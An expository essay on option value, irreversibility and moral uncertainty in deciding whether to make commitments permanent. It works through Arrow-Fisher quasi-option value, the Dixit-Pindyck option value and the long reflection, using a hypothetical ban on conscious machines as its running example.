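# Option value, irreversibility and moral uncertainty in deciding what to make permanent

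## Permanent commitments and the two ways of getting them wrong

A permanent commitment is a rule, value or institution that its makers set up so that later people cannot change it, or can change it only with extreme difficulty. Germany's Basic Law, for instance, forbids any amendment that would affect the principle of human dignity. Deciding whether and when to make such a commitment is difficult because people who decide early usually know less than those who decide later, but some of what an early commitment could have protected may be gone by then.

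In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Metzinger (2021) called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He starts from the premise that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. Nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or a theory of suffering that would apply to computer hardware as well as to nerve cells, so nobody can calculate how likely machines are to suffer, or how badly. There might be no conscious machines for centuries, or there might come to be far more of them than humans. Metzinger thinks it unethical to run an incalculable risk of that size, particularly when its consequences could be "irrevocable". *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that his argument is unsound as he formulated it and rests on a category error.

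Metzinger's ban has an end date, and he pairs it with a research programme whose results could lead to early repeal or an extension. Suppose governments could instead make the ban permanent and enforce it. Someone who shares his premise about suffering would have a strong reason to agree. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of welfare across all beings, might see the same ban as the loss of an enormous number of happy lives. The two could disagree even if they accepted the same account of what machines can feel. A permanent ban would settle their dispute in favour of one of them for everyone who came afterwards.

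### Lock-in and degrees of irreversibility

Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the future, such as its values or its distribution of power, can no longer be changed. A permanent commitment can produce it, but so can a war or an accident. The entry *Value lock-in* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, applies the idea to the values that determine the long-term future of life from Earth. If every government enforced a ban on conscious machines and nobody could build one in secret, the absence of such machines would be locked in.

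Read literally, "can no longer be altered" is a little too strict. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill points out that rulers might keep a society in one shape indefinitely simply because they never want to change it, even though they could. He regards such cases as central examples of lock-in. Defining lock-in by persistence alone would exclude a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, in which no single state lasts. MacAskill prefers the definition in *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), under which a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about its long-run form before that time and much less afterwards.

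There is no sharp threshold for how much uncertainty must disappear before something counts as lock-in, so lock-in shades into the ordinary influence of the past on the future. Irreversibility also comes in degrees. A choice is irreversible to the extent that nobody can later undo it without unacceptable sacrifice. A parliament can usually repeal a statute by a simple majority, while an amendment to the United States Constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. No vote can bring back an extinct species. When someone describes a commitment as permanent, it is useful to ask how hard it would be to undo.

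### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about morality

Much of the theory of choice deals with people who know what they want but do not know what their actions will lead to. In a well-known example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a doctor named Jill is choosing among three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

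Jill's credence (her degree of belief expressed as a probability) is one-half that B is the cure and one-half that C is. A drug's expected value is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If a complete cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, the expected value of B is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and C's is the same. A's is 90, assuming it is certain to give partial relief. Jill ought to prescribe A, although she knows it is not the best drug. The case matters for permanent commitments because the sensible choice under uncertainty need not be the one with the best chance of turning out ideal.

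Jill is uncertain only about facts; she has no doubt that killing her patient would be bad. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is correct, and someone who knew all the facts could still have it. For example, many people are unsure whether fish feel pain, which is a factual question, and how much that pain should count against the pleasure of eating fish, which is a moral one. The ban on conscious machines involves both kinds of uncertainty. Even if researchers established which machines can suffer, they might still not know whether preventing misery takes priority over creating happiness.

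A person can also have credences about moral views, say 0.6 that Metzinger is right to put suffering first and 0.4 that total utilitarianism is correct. Someone torn between two moral theories may not be able to multiply as Jill did, because she had a single scale for a cure and a death, and the two theories may not share one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear how, if at all, the standard theory extends to uncertainty about morality itself.

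Moral beliefs also change over time. Moral learning is a change in moral belief that brings people closer to what is right, or to what they would endorse on full reflection. The usual example is the spread of the belief that slavery is wrong. Value drift is a change in values that is not an improvement by that standard, as when years of war propaganda weaken a population's concern for foreigners.

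The two can be hard to tell apart for those involved. In a comment on *AGI and Lock-In*, Wei Dai imagined a civilisation committed to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds a seemingly convincing argument for a new design of pleasure-producing matter, twice as efficient as the old one. But the argument exploits a flaw in the system's reasoning, and the new design produces something else. The civilisation has drifted from its goal while believing that it has learned to serve it better. An institution might try to rule this out by preventing any reasoning that could shift its values, an extreme that Finnveden and colleagues consider, but doing so would halt progress in philosophy and prevent moral learning.

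Learning can itself cause harm. Metzinger concedes that the research people need to understand artificial suffering, and so prevent it, may be what first creates it.

### Two errors

Suppose a proposed commitment is either right or wrong, at least in the sense that people would endorse or reject it on full reflection, but the people deciding now can't be sure which. They can make it permanent or leave the matter open. Two of the four possible cases are mistakes.

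| | People fix the commitment permanently | People leave the matter open |
|---|---|---|
| **The commitment is right** | The protection holds, even if values later drift | Error: the chance to protect may pass, and harm in the meantime stands |
| **The commitment is wrong** | Error: the mistake stays in force after people have learned better | Later people can still choose otherwise |

If governments allow the creation of conscious machines and those machines live mostly in misery, vast numbers of them may suffer before anyone stops it, and it may even become impossible to stop. If governments permanently ban machines that could have had lives well worth living, those lives never happen, and the people who eventually understand this can do nothing about it.

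If we fail to make a sound ban, a later generation may still pass it, but no one can undo a mistaken ban if it really is permanent. On the other hand, a late ban does nothing for the machines that have already suffered, and a later generation whose values have drifted may not want to pass it. We can't tell from the table alone which mistake to fear more, because that depends on how likely each one is, how much harm it would do, and how much of the harm later people could repair.

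A single rule can also be partly right and partly wrong. Metzinger wants research to establish which kinds of conscious experience, if any, people should build into machines. If research showed that people should build some kinds, a permanent ban on all of them would prevent good lives as well as terrible ones. The wording of a commitment can therefore matter as much as its timing.

### When doing nothing is irreversible

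Options can disappear without anyone deciding to give them up, so leaving a matter open can be less cautious than it seems. If nobody records a language while its last speakers are alive, people who later want to learn it will be unable to. The same could happen with conscious machines. Once developers had built a great many of them, a government that preferred a world without any would have to ask whether it may switch off beings with interests of their own, which is a harder question than whether to create them.

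Some opportunities exist only while people don't know what will happen. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) illustrates this with insurance. Before lightning strikes a house, the homeowner and an insurer can agree on terms that suit them both. Afterwards, the insurer has no reason to offer those terms, so the two would have lost the deal by waiting for better information.

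Other people's actions can also settle a question permanently. Forethought describes leaders of a world government who can secure their position for only ten years, but use those years to secure the next twenty, and the twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and it means that the last good moment to object could come well before anyone holds permanent power. He also considers space being settled on a finders-keepers basis. If star systems proved much easier to defend than to conquer, the groups that were strongest when settlement began could keep their holdings indefinitely, even if nobody had chosen that division of the universe on its merits.

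### Why the question has become pressing

Even the most determined founders have so far had limited power to bind the future, because they die, cannot fully control what their successors will value, and leave behind institutions that depend on people with their own purposes. Some researchers think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can, would remove those limits. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed values without loss and to run institutions that pursued them for at least millions of years. They say much less about whether anyone would do this.

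Forethought goes further and treats lasting effects as reasonably likely. MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future, or roughly a third of what is still undecided about how well things go in the long run. He attributes most of that reduction to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is one philosopher's judgment, and nobody has a way to measure it.

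The economist Robin Hanson is doubtful. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), his review of an earlier book by MacAskill, he observes that firms, cities and nations are already roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. He adds that software can also last forever, but it tends to rot.

If the stability is achievable, it bears on both errors in the table. Finnveden and colleagues think stable institutions with poorly chosen and inflexible values are a threat to humanity's whole future. They also think some kinds of stability may be crucial for humane values or liberal democracy to survive in the long run.

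### Four positions

People who have thought about when to commit take broadly four views.

- Those who would keep options open want to put off permanent commitments until people know much more, perhaps through what Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes as a "long reflection", a stable period, safe from calamity, in which people work out what the best society would be.
- Those who would fix protections early want to secure some values or institutions now, because a worse lock-in might otherwise come first, a thought that MacAskill labelled the "lock-in paradox" in a passage that Hanson's review quotes.
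- Those who favour binding agreements under shared ignorance want rivals to commit before anyone knows who will come out ahead, as the United States and China would if they adopted the division of future resources that Forethought discusses.
- Those who prefer revisable commitments want rules that bind now but can change under conditions fixed in advance, in the spirit of the proposal in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* to make new arrangements for global governance explicitly temporary.

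Much of the disagreement is about moral learning. If people will understand ethics much better in a century, there is a great deal to gain by leaving the decision to them, but if their values are more likely to drift, a protection that exists today may be better than anything they would choose. The positions also differ on how long a commitment would last, since a ban that collapsed within fifty years would do less damage if it were wrong and less good if it were right. People who agreed on both points would still have to decide what to do when a suffering-first view and total utilitarianism have opposite implications for the same machines, and nobody can justify the credences needed to weigh them against each other.

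## The economics of irreversible decisions

Economists first worked out the theory of irreversible choice for decisions about building on wild land. The standard tool for such decisions is cost-benefit analysis. An analyst estimates a project's benefits and costs in each future year, gives less weight to later ones, and subtracts the total costs from the total benefits. The result is the project's expected net present value, and the usual rule is to go ahead if it is positive.

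Two 1974 papers, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty*, showed that the rule of building whenever a project's net present value is positive can undervalue leaving the land alone. This happens when the project can't be undone, its consequences are uncertain, and people will know more about them later. A positive net present value means that building now is better than never building, but waiting to learn more before deciding could be better still.

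### Hells Canyon

Hells Canyon, on the Snake River in the north-western United States, is the deepest gorge in North America. Around 1970, two power suppliers were seeking a federal licence to dam it. In *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) worked out whether the most profitable version of the scheme, High Mountain Sheep, was worth the loss of the canyon.

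By the usual method, the dam's benefits came to about $2.9 million a year. Analysts compared a dam with the cheapest other source of the same power and counted the saving, which they assumed would stay the same throughout the dam's life. Fisher and colleagues objected that the alternatives would get cheaper as new power stations replaced old ones. Ignoring this overstated the dam's gross benefits by only 5 to 11 per cent, but the dam was not much cheaper than the alternatives to begin with, so correcting the error cut its net present value by about half.

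The benefits of leaving the canyon alone, however, were likely to grow, because the number of people who wanted to visit wilderness was rising quickly, they had more money to spend on it, and nobody could make another canyon.

The economists could not put a price on everything the canyon offered, such as rare material for scientific research, so they asked how much its preservation would have to be worth in the first year, given the expected growth, to match the dam over the long run. With a discount rate of 9 per cent and their central assumptions about growth, the answer was $80,122. They estimated that visitors were already getting $895,000 a year from the canyon, $420,000 of it from fishing and the rest from hunting. Simply comparing $0.9 million with $2.9 million would have favoured the dam.

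These figures are rough. Nobody had systematically studied demand for the canyon, so the economists multiplied the number of visitor-days by assumed values, such as $5 for a day's fishing. The conclusion also depends on demand growing for decades. But their estimate of the first-year benefit could have been much too high without changing the conclusion. Across all the growth and discount rates in their main table, the first-year benefit needed to justify preservation never exceeded about $147,000, roughly a sixth of their estimate.

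The argument depends on irreversibility. If engineers could have removed the dam and restored the canyon at little cost, it might have made sense to build it and take it down once power was cheap and wilderness scarce. Because this was not possible, Fisher and colleagues concluded that it can be right to hold back from a project that passes a test of current benefits and costs, if people will soon want to undo it. A decision against the dam was easier to revise, since someone could still build it if energy costs rose unexpectedly.

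Learning plays almost no part in this calculation. The economists used their best estimates of how demand and technology would change, and gave no value to the chance of finding out more. Arrow and Fisher's paper, then awaiting publication, dealt with the value of that chance.

### A model with two periods

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the argument in a model with two periods. The argument applies to permanent rules as well as to dams, and we can illustrate it with the permanent ban on conscious machines from the previous section, using invented numbers. A government must decide now whether to impose the ban. At the start of the second period, scientists will know what the machines' lives would be like. For simplicity, we assume the government cannot impose a temporary ban.

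Having no ban counts as 0 in both periods, so every figure measures the difference that a ban makes. In the first period it would prevent suffering worth 5. In the second it would be worth another 20 if the machines would have been miserable, and −30 if they would have had good lives. The government's credence in misery is 0.6, and all the second-period figures already allow for discounting. The expected value of fixing the ban now is

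5 + (0.6 × 20) + (0.4 × −30) = 5 + 12 − 12 = 5.

This is more than the 0 from never having a ban, so an analyst following the usual rule would recommend imposing it.

If the government leaves the matter open, it gets 0 in the first period and can still choose in the second. Suppose nobody learns anything in the meantime. A ban in the second period would then have an expected value of 12 − 12 = 0, the same as having no ban, so leaving the matter open would be worth 0.

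If people do learn, the government will impose the ban when the machines would be miserable and decline to impose it when they would have good lives. The expected value of leaving the matter open is then

(0.6 × 20) + (0.4 × 0) = 12.

Quasi-option value is the value of the learning that people can use if they do not take an irreversible step now. Here, leaving the matter open is worth 12 with learning and 0 without it, so the quasi-option value is 12 − 0 = 12. Fixing the ban is worth 5, so leaving the matter open is better by 12 − 5 = 7, and the usual rule was wrong to favor fixing the ban.

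This does not depend on the particular numbers. Write *B* for the value of the second period and *E* for an expected value. In the second period, a government that leaves the matter open gets

- without learning: max { *E*[*B*(ban)], *E*[*B*(no ban)] };
- with learning: *E*[ max { *B*(ban), *B*(no ban) } ].

A government that learns nothing before it decides has to choose the single policy with the best average result across all the possibilities. If it learns which possibility is true, it can choose the best policy for that one, so the average is taken over the best result in each case. Learning can't make the average result worse, because an informed government could always choose the policy it would have chosen in ignorance. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, which Fisher and Hanemann used to show that quasi-option value is never negative.

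If the government has already fixed the ban, learning is worth nothing to it, because it can no longer change course.

A simpler form of the comparison follows from the algebra in Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985). The gain of 20 cancels out because it is available whether the government acts now or later, so a larger gain in the good case would not strengthen the argument for acting now. That leaves the 5 that the ban would secure in the first period, set against the expected loss from being stuck with a bad ban, which is 0.4 × 30 = 12. With these figures, the government should make the ban permanent now only if its first-period benefit is above 12 or the chance that it is a mistake is below one in six.

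The result holds even for a government that is indifferent to risk, because the model uses plain expected values. Arrow and Fisher chose the name "quasi-option value" because economists already used "option value" for the extra amount that people who dislike risk might pay to keep a good available. Fisher (1997) explained in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that this extra amount can be positive or negative.

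### What quasi-option value does and does not measure

Quasi-option value is never negative, but waiting can still be the wrong choice, and Arrow and Fisher never claimed that people should avoid every irreversible step. If the ban's first-period benefit were 15 instead of 5, fixing it would be worth 15 and leaving the matter open would still be worth 12, so the government should fix the ban. The quasi-option value would still be 12. The economist Myrick Freeman argued in 1984 that quasi-option value could be negative. According to Fisher and Hanemann, he had confused it with the net benefit of waiting, which is 7 in the original example and −3 in this one.

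They agreed with Freeman that quasi-option value is not a separate benefit for analysts to measure and add on. An analyst who values leaving the matter open at 12 has already counted learning, so adding another 12 would count it twice. The correction is for someone who has left learning out and so compares 0 for leaving the matter open with 5 for the ban. Subtracting 12 from the ban's value for the learning it would waste gives −7, so leaving the matter open correctly ranks higher.

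Quasi-option value is also not the most that the government should pay for research. Leaving the matter open is worth 12 before the cost of research, and the government could get 5 by fixing the ban without any research, so the research is worth at most 12 − 5 = 7. If it cost 8, leaving the matter open would be worth only 12 − 8 = 4, and the government would do better to fix the ban. Fisher and Hanemann therefore call quasi-option value a conditional value of information, meaning what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to leave the matter open.

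People rarely find out the whole truth. Suppose that the scientists' conclusion has only an 80 per cent chance of being correct, whether or not the machines would be miserable. The government imposes the ban if the scientists conclude that they would be. The probability of a correct ban is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the probability of a mistaken one is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Leaving the matter open is therefore worth (0.48 × 20) − (0.08 × 30) = 7.2, which is still more than the 5 from fixing the ban. If the scientists' accuracy were below about 71 per cent, fixing the ban would be better.

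Waiting for research can be worthwhile even if the research is unlikely to favour the option that waiting preserves. Graham-Tomasi's review *Quasi-Option Value* (1993) uses the example of tropical rainforests. People understand the forests' value to medicine and the climate less well than the price of timber, and the prospect of better research is a reason to conserve more forest now. The research may show that the forests are worth less than people think, but loggers can still cut them down then.

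Fisher and Hanemann tried the model on a wild perennial relative of maize found in a remote part of Mexico's Sierra de Manantlán. Plant breeders hoped to use it to develop a perennial crop, but clearing the land would have destroyed the plant. Using partly invented figures, Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25 per cent chance that preserving the plant would bring any benefit and a 90 per cent chance that developing the land would. The expected future benefits were $3.1 billion for development and only $0.76 billion for preservation. Even so, quasi-option value came to $328 million. Development should go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. This figure depends entirely on the assumed probabilities, but the example shows that learning can matter even when one option looks much better than the other.

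### The Dixit-Pindyck option value

In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared a firm's investment opportunity to a call option, a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that can put off building a factory has a similar right, which it uses up when it builds. They define option value as the firm's highest expected payoff when it can invest now or later, minus its highest expected payoff when it must invest now or never.

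If the government can learn more before deciding on the ban, its best choice is to leave the matter open, which is worth 12. If it had to choose now or never, it would fix the ban and get 5. The Dixit-Pindyck option value is therefore 12 − 5 = 7, while the quasi-option value is 12.

Fisher argued that quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck option value were equivalent. His proof subtracts one maximum value from another and cancels their common terms, which works only if waiting is the best choice in both cases. The ban example does not meet this condition. Mensink and Requate (2005) showed that the measures differ, and Traeger (2013) extended their result in *What's the Option?* (published in 2014 as *On option values in environmental and resource economics*). In his account, quasi-option value is the value of learning for someone who postpones, while the Dixit-Pindyck option value is the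 net gain from postponing when one expects to learn.

Traeger adds a third quantity, the simple option value, which is the value of being able to act later even if one learns nothing. In the original example it is 0, because a second-period ban has an expected value of 0 without learning. If the probability that the machines would be miserable rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the later ban becomes worth having even without learning, and the measures are no longer equal.

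| Measure | How to calculate it | Misery has probability 0.6 | Misery has probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Net present value | Fixing the ban now, minus never having one | 5 | 15 |
| Quasi-option value | Leaving it open with learning, minus leaving it open without | 12 | 6 |
| Simple option value | Leaving it open without learning, minus never having a ban | 0 | 10 |
| Pure postponement value | Leaving it open without learning, minus fixing the ban now | −5 | −5 |
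| Dixit-Pindyck option value | Best choice with learning, minus best choice if now or never | 7 | 1 |

Traeger shows that one should act now only if the net present value is greater than the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. With a probability of 0.8, the net present value is 15, the quasi-option value is 6 and the simple option value is 10, so waiting is better by 1. This is true even though the net present value is more than twice the quasi-option value, because by waiting the government gives up only the 5 from the first period, and the other 10 is still available in the second.

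Mensink and Requate put this differently. In cases like these two, the Dixit-Pindyck option value equals quasi-option value plus what they call pure postponement value, the gain or loss from delay when nobody learns anything by waiting. That gives 12 − 5 = 7 in the first case and 6 − 5 = 1 in the second. Their formula doesn't cover every case. If the first-period benefit were 15 and the probability of misery 0.6, the formula would give 12 − 15 = −3, but the Dixit-Pindyck option value would be 0, because a government that would lose by waiting doesn't have to wait.

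The Dixit-Pindyck measure is more convenient for someone who only wants to know whether to wait, since waiting is better whenever the measure is positive. Quasi-option value is more useful for seeing how much of the case for waiting comes from learning. It matters which one someone means when they claim that leaving a question open has a large option value, because committing today can still be right when the quasi-option value is large.

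### When the commitment is a matter of degree

The government in the example either imposes the ban or does not, but other commitments vary in size. A country can set aside more or less land forever, or tie up more or less of its wealth in a project. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need changing when there is a range of possible levels of development.

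The best-known treatment of such choices is by Larry Epstein (1980). *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) sets out and discusses his theorem. Let *x* be the size of the first step. Later, people receive news, revise their beliefs, and do as well as they can given *x*. Let *J* be the value they can then expect, which depends on *x* and their revised beliefs. The slope of *J* with respect to *x* measures how much a slightly larger first step would help or hinder them.

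Better information makes people's later beliefs more spread out. If someone has a credence of 0.6 and learns nothing, it will still be 0.6 in the second period. If they learn the truth instead, it will be either 1 or 0, though the average is still 0.6. Epstein's theorem concerns how this spread affects the slope of *J*.

- If the slope is a concave function of beliefs, meaning that its graph bends downwards, spreading the beliefs out lowers its average. A larger first step becomes less attractive, and the best *x* is no larger than it would have been with poorer information.
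- If the slope is a convex function of beliefs, so that its graph bends upwards, spreading them out raises the average, and the best *x* is no smaller.

The theorem's condition does not include irreversibility. If the graph curves upward in some places and downward in others, the theorem does not determine whether better information leads people to keep more options open. That depends on the details of what they value and how their choices interact over time.

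Epstein's example of saving shows how the usual conclusion, that the prospect of learning is a reason to keep options open, can fail. A person divides their wealth among three periods of life. What they save in the first earns a known return. What they save in the second earns an uncertain one, but they learn something about it before deciding how much to save then. They can't save what they have already spent, so saving more at the start keeps more options open. The prospect of learning makes them save more at the start if they are willing enough to move spending from one period to another, but less if they strongly prefer steady spending. In the second case, they expect the information to help them use their remaining money well, which makes their later life look better, so they even things out by spending more now.

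Narain and colleagues regard this as a special case that arises when people care more about how each period goes than about the total. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up the benefits over time. But a generation deciding what to leave to its descendants might well care about fairness between periods. If it did, and it expected its descendants to be much wiser, it might reasonably leave them less room to choose.

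Epstein thought the usual conclusion also failed for a firm that has to choose its machinery before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. The prospect of learning the price leads the firm to buy less machinery if workers can easily replace machines, and more if they can't. Narain and colleagues reply that the firm is keeping its options open in both cases, because the amount of machinery that counts as flexible changes too. Their reply depends on measuring flexibility by the range of output the firm can produce, which is reasonable. But on any definition, we need to know how the firm works to tell whether the prospect of learning favours a larger or a smaller purchase. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* offers a condition that is easier to apply: people who expect to learn will keep more options open if information is worth more to them the more flexible they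 are.

### Learning by acting

The two-period model assumes that scientists make their discoveries whatever the government does. Freeman, and separately Miller and Lad (1984), pointed out that people can sometimes learn about an irreversible step only by taking it. Fisher and Hanemann accepted that the usual conclusion does not hold in such cases. They gave the example of oil off the California coast, where drilling exploratory wells may be the only way to find out whether there is enough to be worth extracting.

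Suppose a country is considering a new voting system. Any region that adopts it will be unable to go back, and people can find out how well it works only by using it. The numbers are the same as for the ban. If no region adopts it, nobody learns anything and the value is 0. If the whole country adopts it, the expected value is 5, though people will be unable to act on what they learn about whether it works. Acting now is therefore better than waiting.

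But the country could also begin with a tenth of its population. It would gain 0.5 in the first period. If the system worked, everyone else could adopt it and the country would gain the full 20, and if it did not, only a tenth of the loss would be permanent. The expected value is

0.5 + (0.6 × 20) − (0.4 × 3) = 11.3.

This is much better than adopting the system everywhere at once. A trial with a twentieth of the population would be better still, if people learned just as much from it. Freeman assumed that any development, however small, would provide all the information. Fisher and Hanemann observe that if people learn more from larger trials, an intermediate size may be best.

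They also doubt that cases like this are typical. Biologists can study the medicinal uses of a plant without clearing the forest around it, and people are usually more uncertain about the value of what they would destroy than about the value of what they would build. This is reasonable for wild land, but rules and institutions may be different, since it is hard to predict how people will behave under a constitution before anyone has lived under it. Conscious machines could pose the same problem, given Metzinger's point that research on their suffering may first create it.

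### When both choices are irreversible

A decision not to build on wild land is easy to reverse, but a decision to do nothing about pollution may not be. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) gives the example of a lake polluted with sewage. If trout die out and another species replaces them, the trout may never return, even after the water is clean. But if the authorities build a treatment plant and later decide they don't need it, they can stop using it. In this case, controlling the pollution keeps options open, so the prospect of learning more can be a reason to act.

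They call a period critical if authorities who fail to control pollution in that period would never find it worth doing later, whatever they learned. A decision can therefore be irreversible in practice even if it could be undone in principle. For example, a steel mill beside a lake could become a bowling alley, but the decision to build the mill is irreversible in practice if nobody would ever find it worth converting.

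Climate policy can be irreversible whether a country acts or waits. A country that replaces its power stations can't recover the money if warming turns out to be mild, and the carbon dioxide it emits before then stays in the atmosphere for a very long time even if warming turns out to be severe. The OECD notes that a policy's costs can be irreversible as well as its benefits, and gives the example of money spent on a fishing fleet.

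A hypothetical clean-energy programme costs 10. It prevents damage worth 30 if warming is severe, which has a probability of one-half, and none if warming is mild. Starting now has an expected net value of (0.5 × 30) − 10 = 5. If the government waits until it knows how severe the warming will be, it can avoid spending the 10 in the mild case, but in the severe case some damage will have become unavoidable.

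If the unavoidable damage is 4, a late start prevents 26, and waiting is worth 0.5 × (26 − 10) = 8, which is better than starting now. If the unavoidable damage is 16, a late start prevents only 14, and waiting is worth 0.5 × (14 − 10) = 2, so the government should start now. Both the money it might waste by acting early and the damage it might cause by acting late are irreversible, so the choice depends on which is larger.

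The prospect of learning can also strengthen the case for acting now. Suppose the unavoidable damage is at least 20, so that a late start would prevent no more damage than it cost. Information would then be worthless to a government that had waited. Suppose also that 6 of the programme's cost of 10 goes on running it after the news arrives, and that the government can stop paying if warming is mild. An early start is then worth 5 without learning and 5 + (0.5 × 6) = 8 with it.

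In general, one has to compare how much information would be worth after each choice. In the simple model of the ban, it was worth 12 to a government that left the matter open and nothing to one that did not, so learning could only favour waiting. When both choices leave some options open and close others, learning can favour either one. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, reached a similar conclusion. A chance that people will be unable to reduce a policy later is a reason to start with less of it, and a chance that they will be unable to increase it is a reason to start with more. If they may be unable to change it in either direction, the combined effect could favour starting with less or with more.

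Fisher and Hanemann suspected that controlling pollution would usually leave people better able to use new information than letting it continue, but they thought only case studies could show whether this was so. The question is harder if the damage becomes irreversible only after some years, because the authorities might then learn something in time to act on it.

### The same decision-maker, still able to act

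The two-period model assumes that whoever decides in the second period has the same aims as whoever decided in the first, and can still carry out the decision. This assumption is easy to miss when the subject is a dam. The value of 12 for leaving the ban open depends on a later government making the choice that the present government would make if it knew the facts. A later government with worse aims could use the same knowledge to do harm, and it is less clear that people will learn about values the way scientists learn about facts.

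Even a government with the right aims may have no choice left. Fisher and Hanemann point out that information has no economic value to a decision-maker who is not free to act on it. If companies had built so many conscious machines by the second period that no ban could work, leaving the matter open would have been worth 0, however much scientists had discovered. With the figures used here, leaving it open is better than fixing the ban only if the chance that a well-informed government with the same aims can still act exceeds five in twelve.

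## The case for keeping options open until more is known

In the two-period model, leaving a matter open is better if people will learn enough, give up little by waiting, and can still act on what they learn. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill think that humanity's largest decisions could meet these conditions. They would have people spend centuries or longer working out what is worth aiming for before redesigning human biology or settling other star systems.

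### The argument

Their case has six premises and a conclusion.

1. Earlier generations were confident of moral views that now seem appalling.
2. We have no good reason to think that ours is the first generation to avoid serious moral error, so we are probably making mistakes that we can't see.
3. People with more time, knowledge and security could find and correct some of these mistakes.
4. Some coming decisions will be impossible to reverse and will largely determine how good the future is.
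5. Compared with everything that depends on those decisions, even a delay of thousands of years costs very little.
6. People can put the decisions off and still be able to make them well.
7. Therefore, people should put them off until they know much more.

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces an interview in which MacAskill supports the first premise with the example of Aristotle, who was extremely clever and cared deeply about ethics, yet defended slavery because he thought some people could not have good lives without it. Intelligence and sincerity did not protect him from this mistake, so we can't assume that they protect us from others. People have since recognised his mistake, and may have fewer left to find about slavery. But until recently hardly anyone had to think about conscious machines or the ownership of star systems, and one serious error could ruin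 a permanent decision about either.

The third premise is harder to support, since philosophers still disagree about so much. *Heinlein's Wager Against Nihilism Toward Moral Discovery*, from Human Progress, suggests that moral philosophy may be in its infancy, like physics before Newton. In 1790 Immanuel Kant declared that no Newton would ever explain even a blade of grass, and Darwin arguably proved him wrong in less than a century. Slow progress so far doesn't rule out a breakthrough in moral philosophy, but it doesn't show that one is coming or how much moral learning to expect.

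The sixth premise assumes that later people will choose at least as well as we would, which those who favour early protection doubt.

MacAskill admits that it might seem self-serving for a moral philosopher to conclude that moral philosophy is incredibly important. He responds that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises.

### The long reflection

*The Precipice* (Ord 2020) sets out a plan in three phases. First, humanity reaches existential security, where the risk of extinction, or of a collapse from which it could never recover, is low and stays low. In the second phase, the long reflection, people work out what they truly want. They set about achieving it only in the third phase. Robin Hanson (2021) quoted this plan at length in *'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea* before attacking it.

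The reflection would aim at a final answer about what kind of future is best. In the passages that the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022) copies from the book, Ord hopes for the true answer, if moral questions have one, and otherwise for the answer people would converge on under ideal reflection. If convergence proved impossible, he would look for the best compromise among the remaining views, which might mean dividing up the galaxies.

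Ord wants people to be confident about the broad shape of what they are aiming at before each step that could lock in a large part of the future, but he doesn't ask them to stop all change. One of his examples of such a step is the genetic improvement of human biology.

MacAskill has imagined ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, with far better technology and scientific knowledge than ours. He compares this to a person thinking about their values before choosing a career. In the meantime, he would commit only to things that look good on almost any moral view, such as greater intelligence, a better understanding of the world and more empathy.

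MacAskill also thinks it would be reckless to tell an advanced AI system to work out what is right and then do it. AI systems could supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of experience that bear on moral questions, but people would make the judgments themselves or hand them over very gradually. The reflection is attractive partly because of the assumption that there is a correct answer, but MacAskill says he would become more suspicious of that assumption if vast numbers of well-informed people thought for that long and still failed to agree.

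### Viatopia

MacAskill now regards the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, which he calls viatopia. In a Forethought essay from January 2026, he defines viatopia as an intermediate stage from which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. People can often recognise a good intermediate stage without knowing their final destination. A teenager with no career in mind can still see that an education will keep options open, and lost travellers can climb to higher ground to look around.

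MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which means deciding what an ideal society would be and aiming for it. Every generation has had people who were sure they knew what that society would be, and their descendants found the mistakes obvious. He expects any utopia we designed today to look abhorrent to people who understood ethics better.

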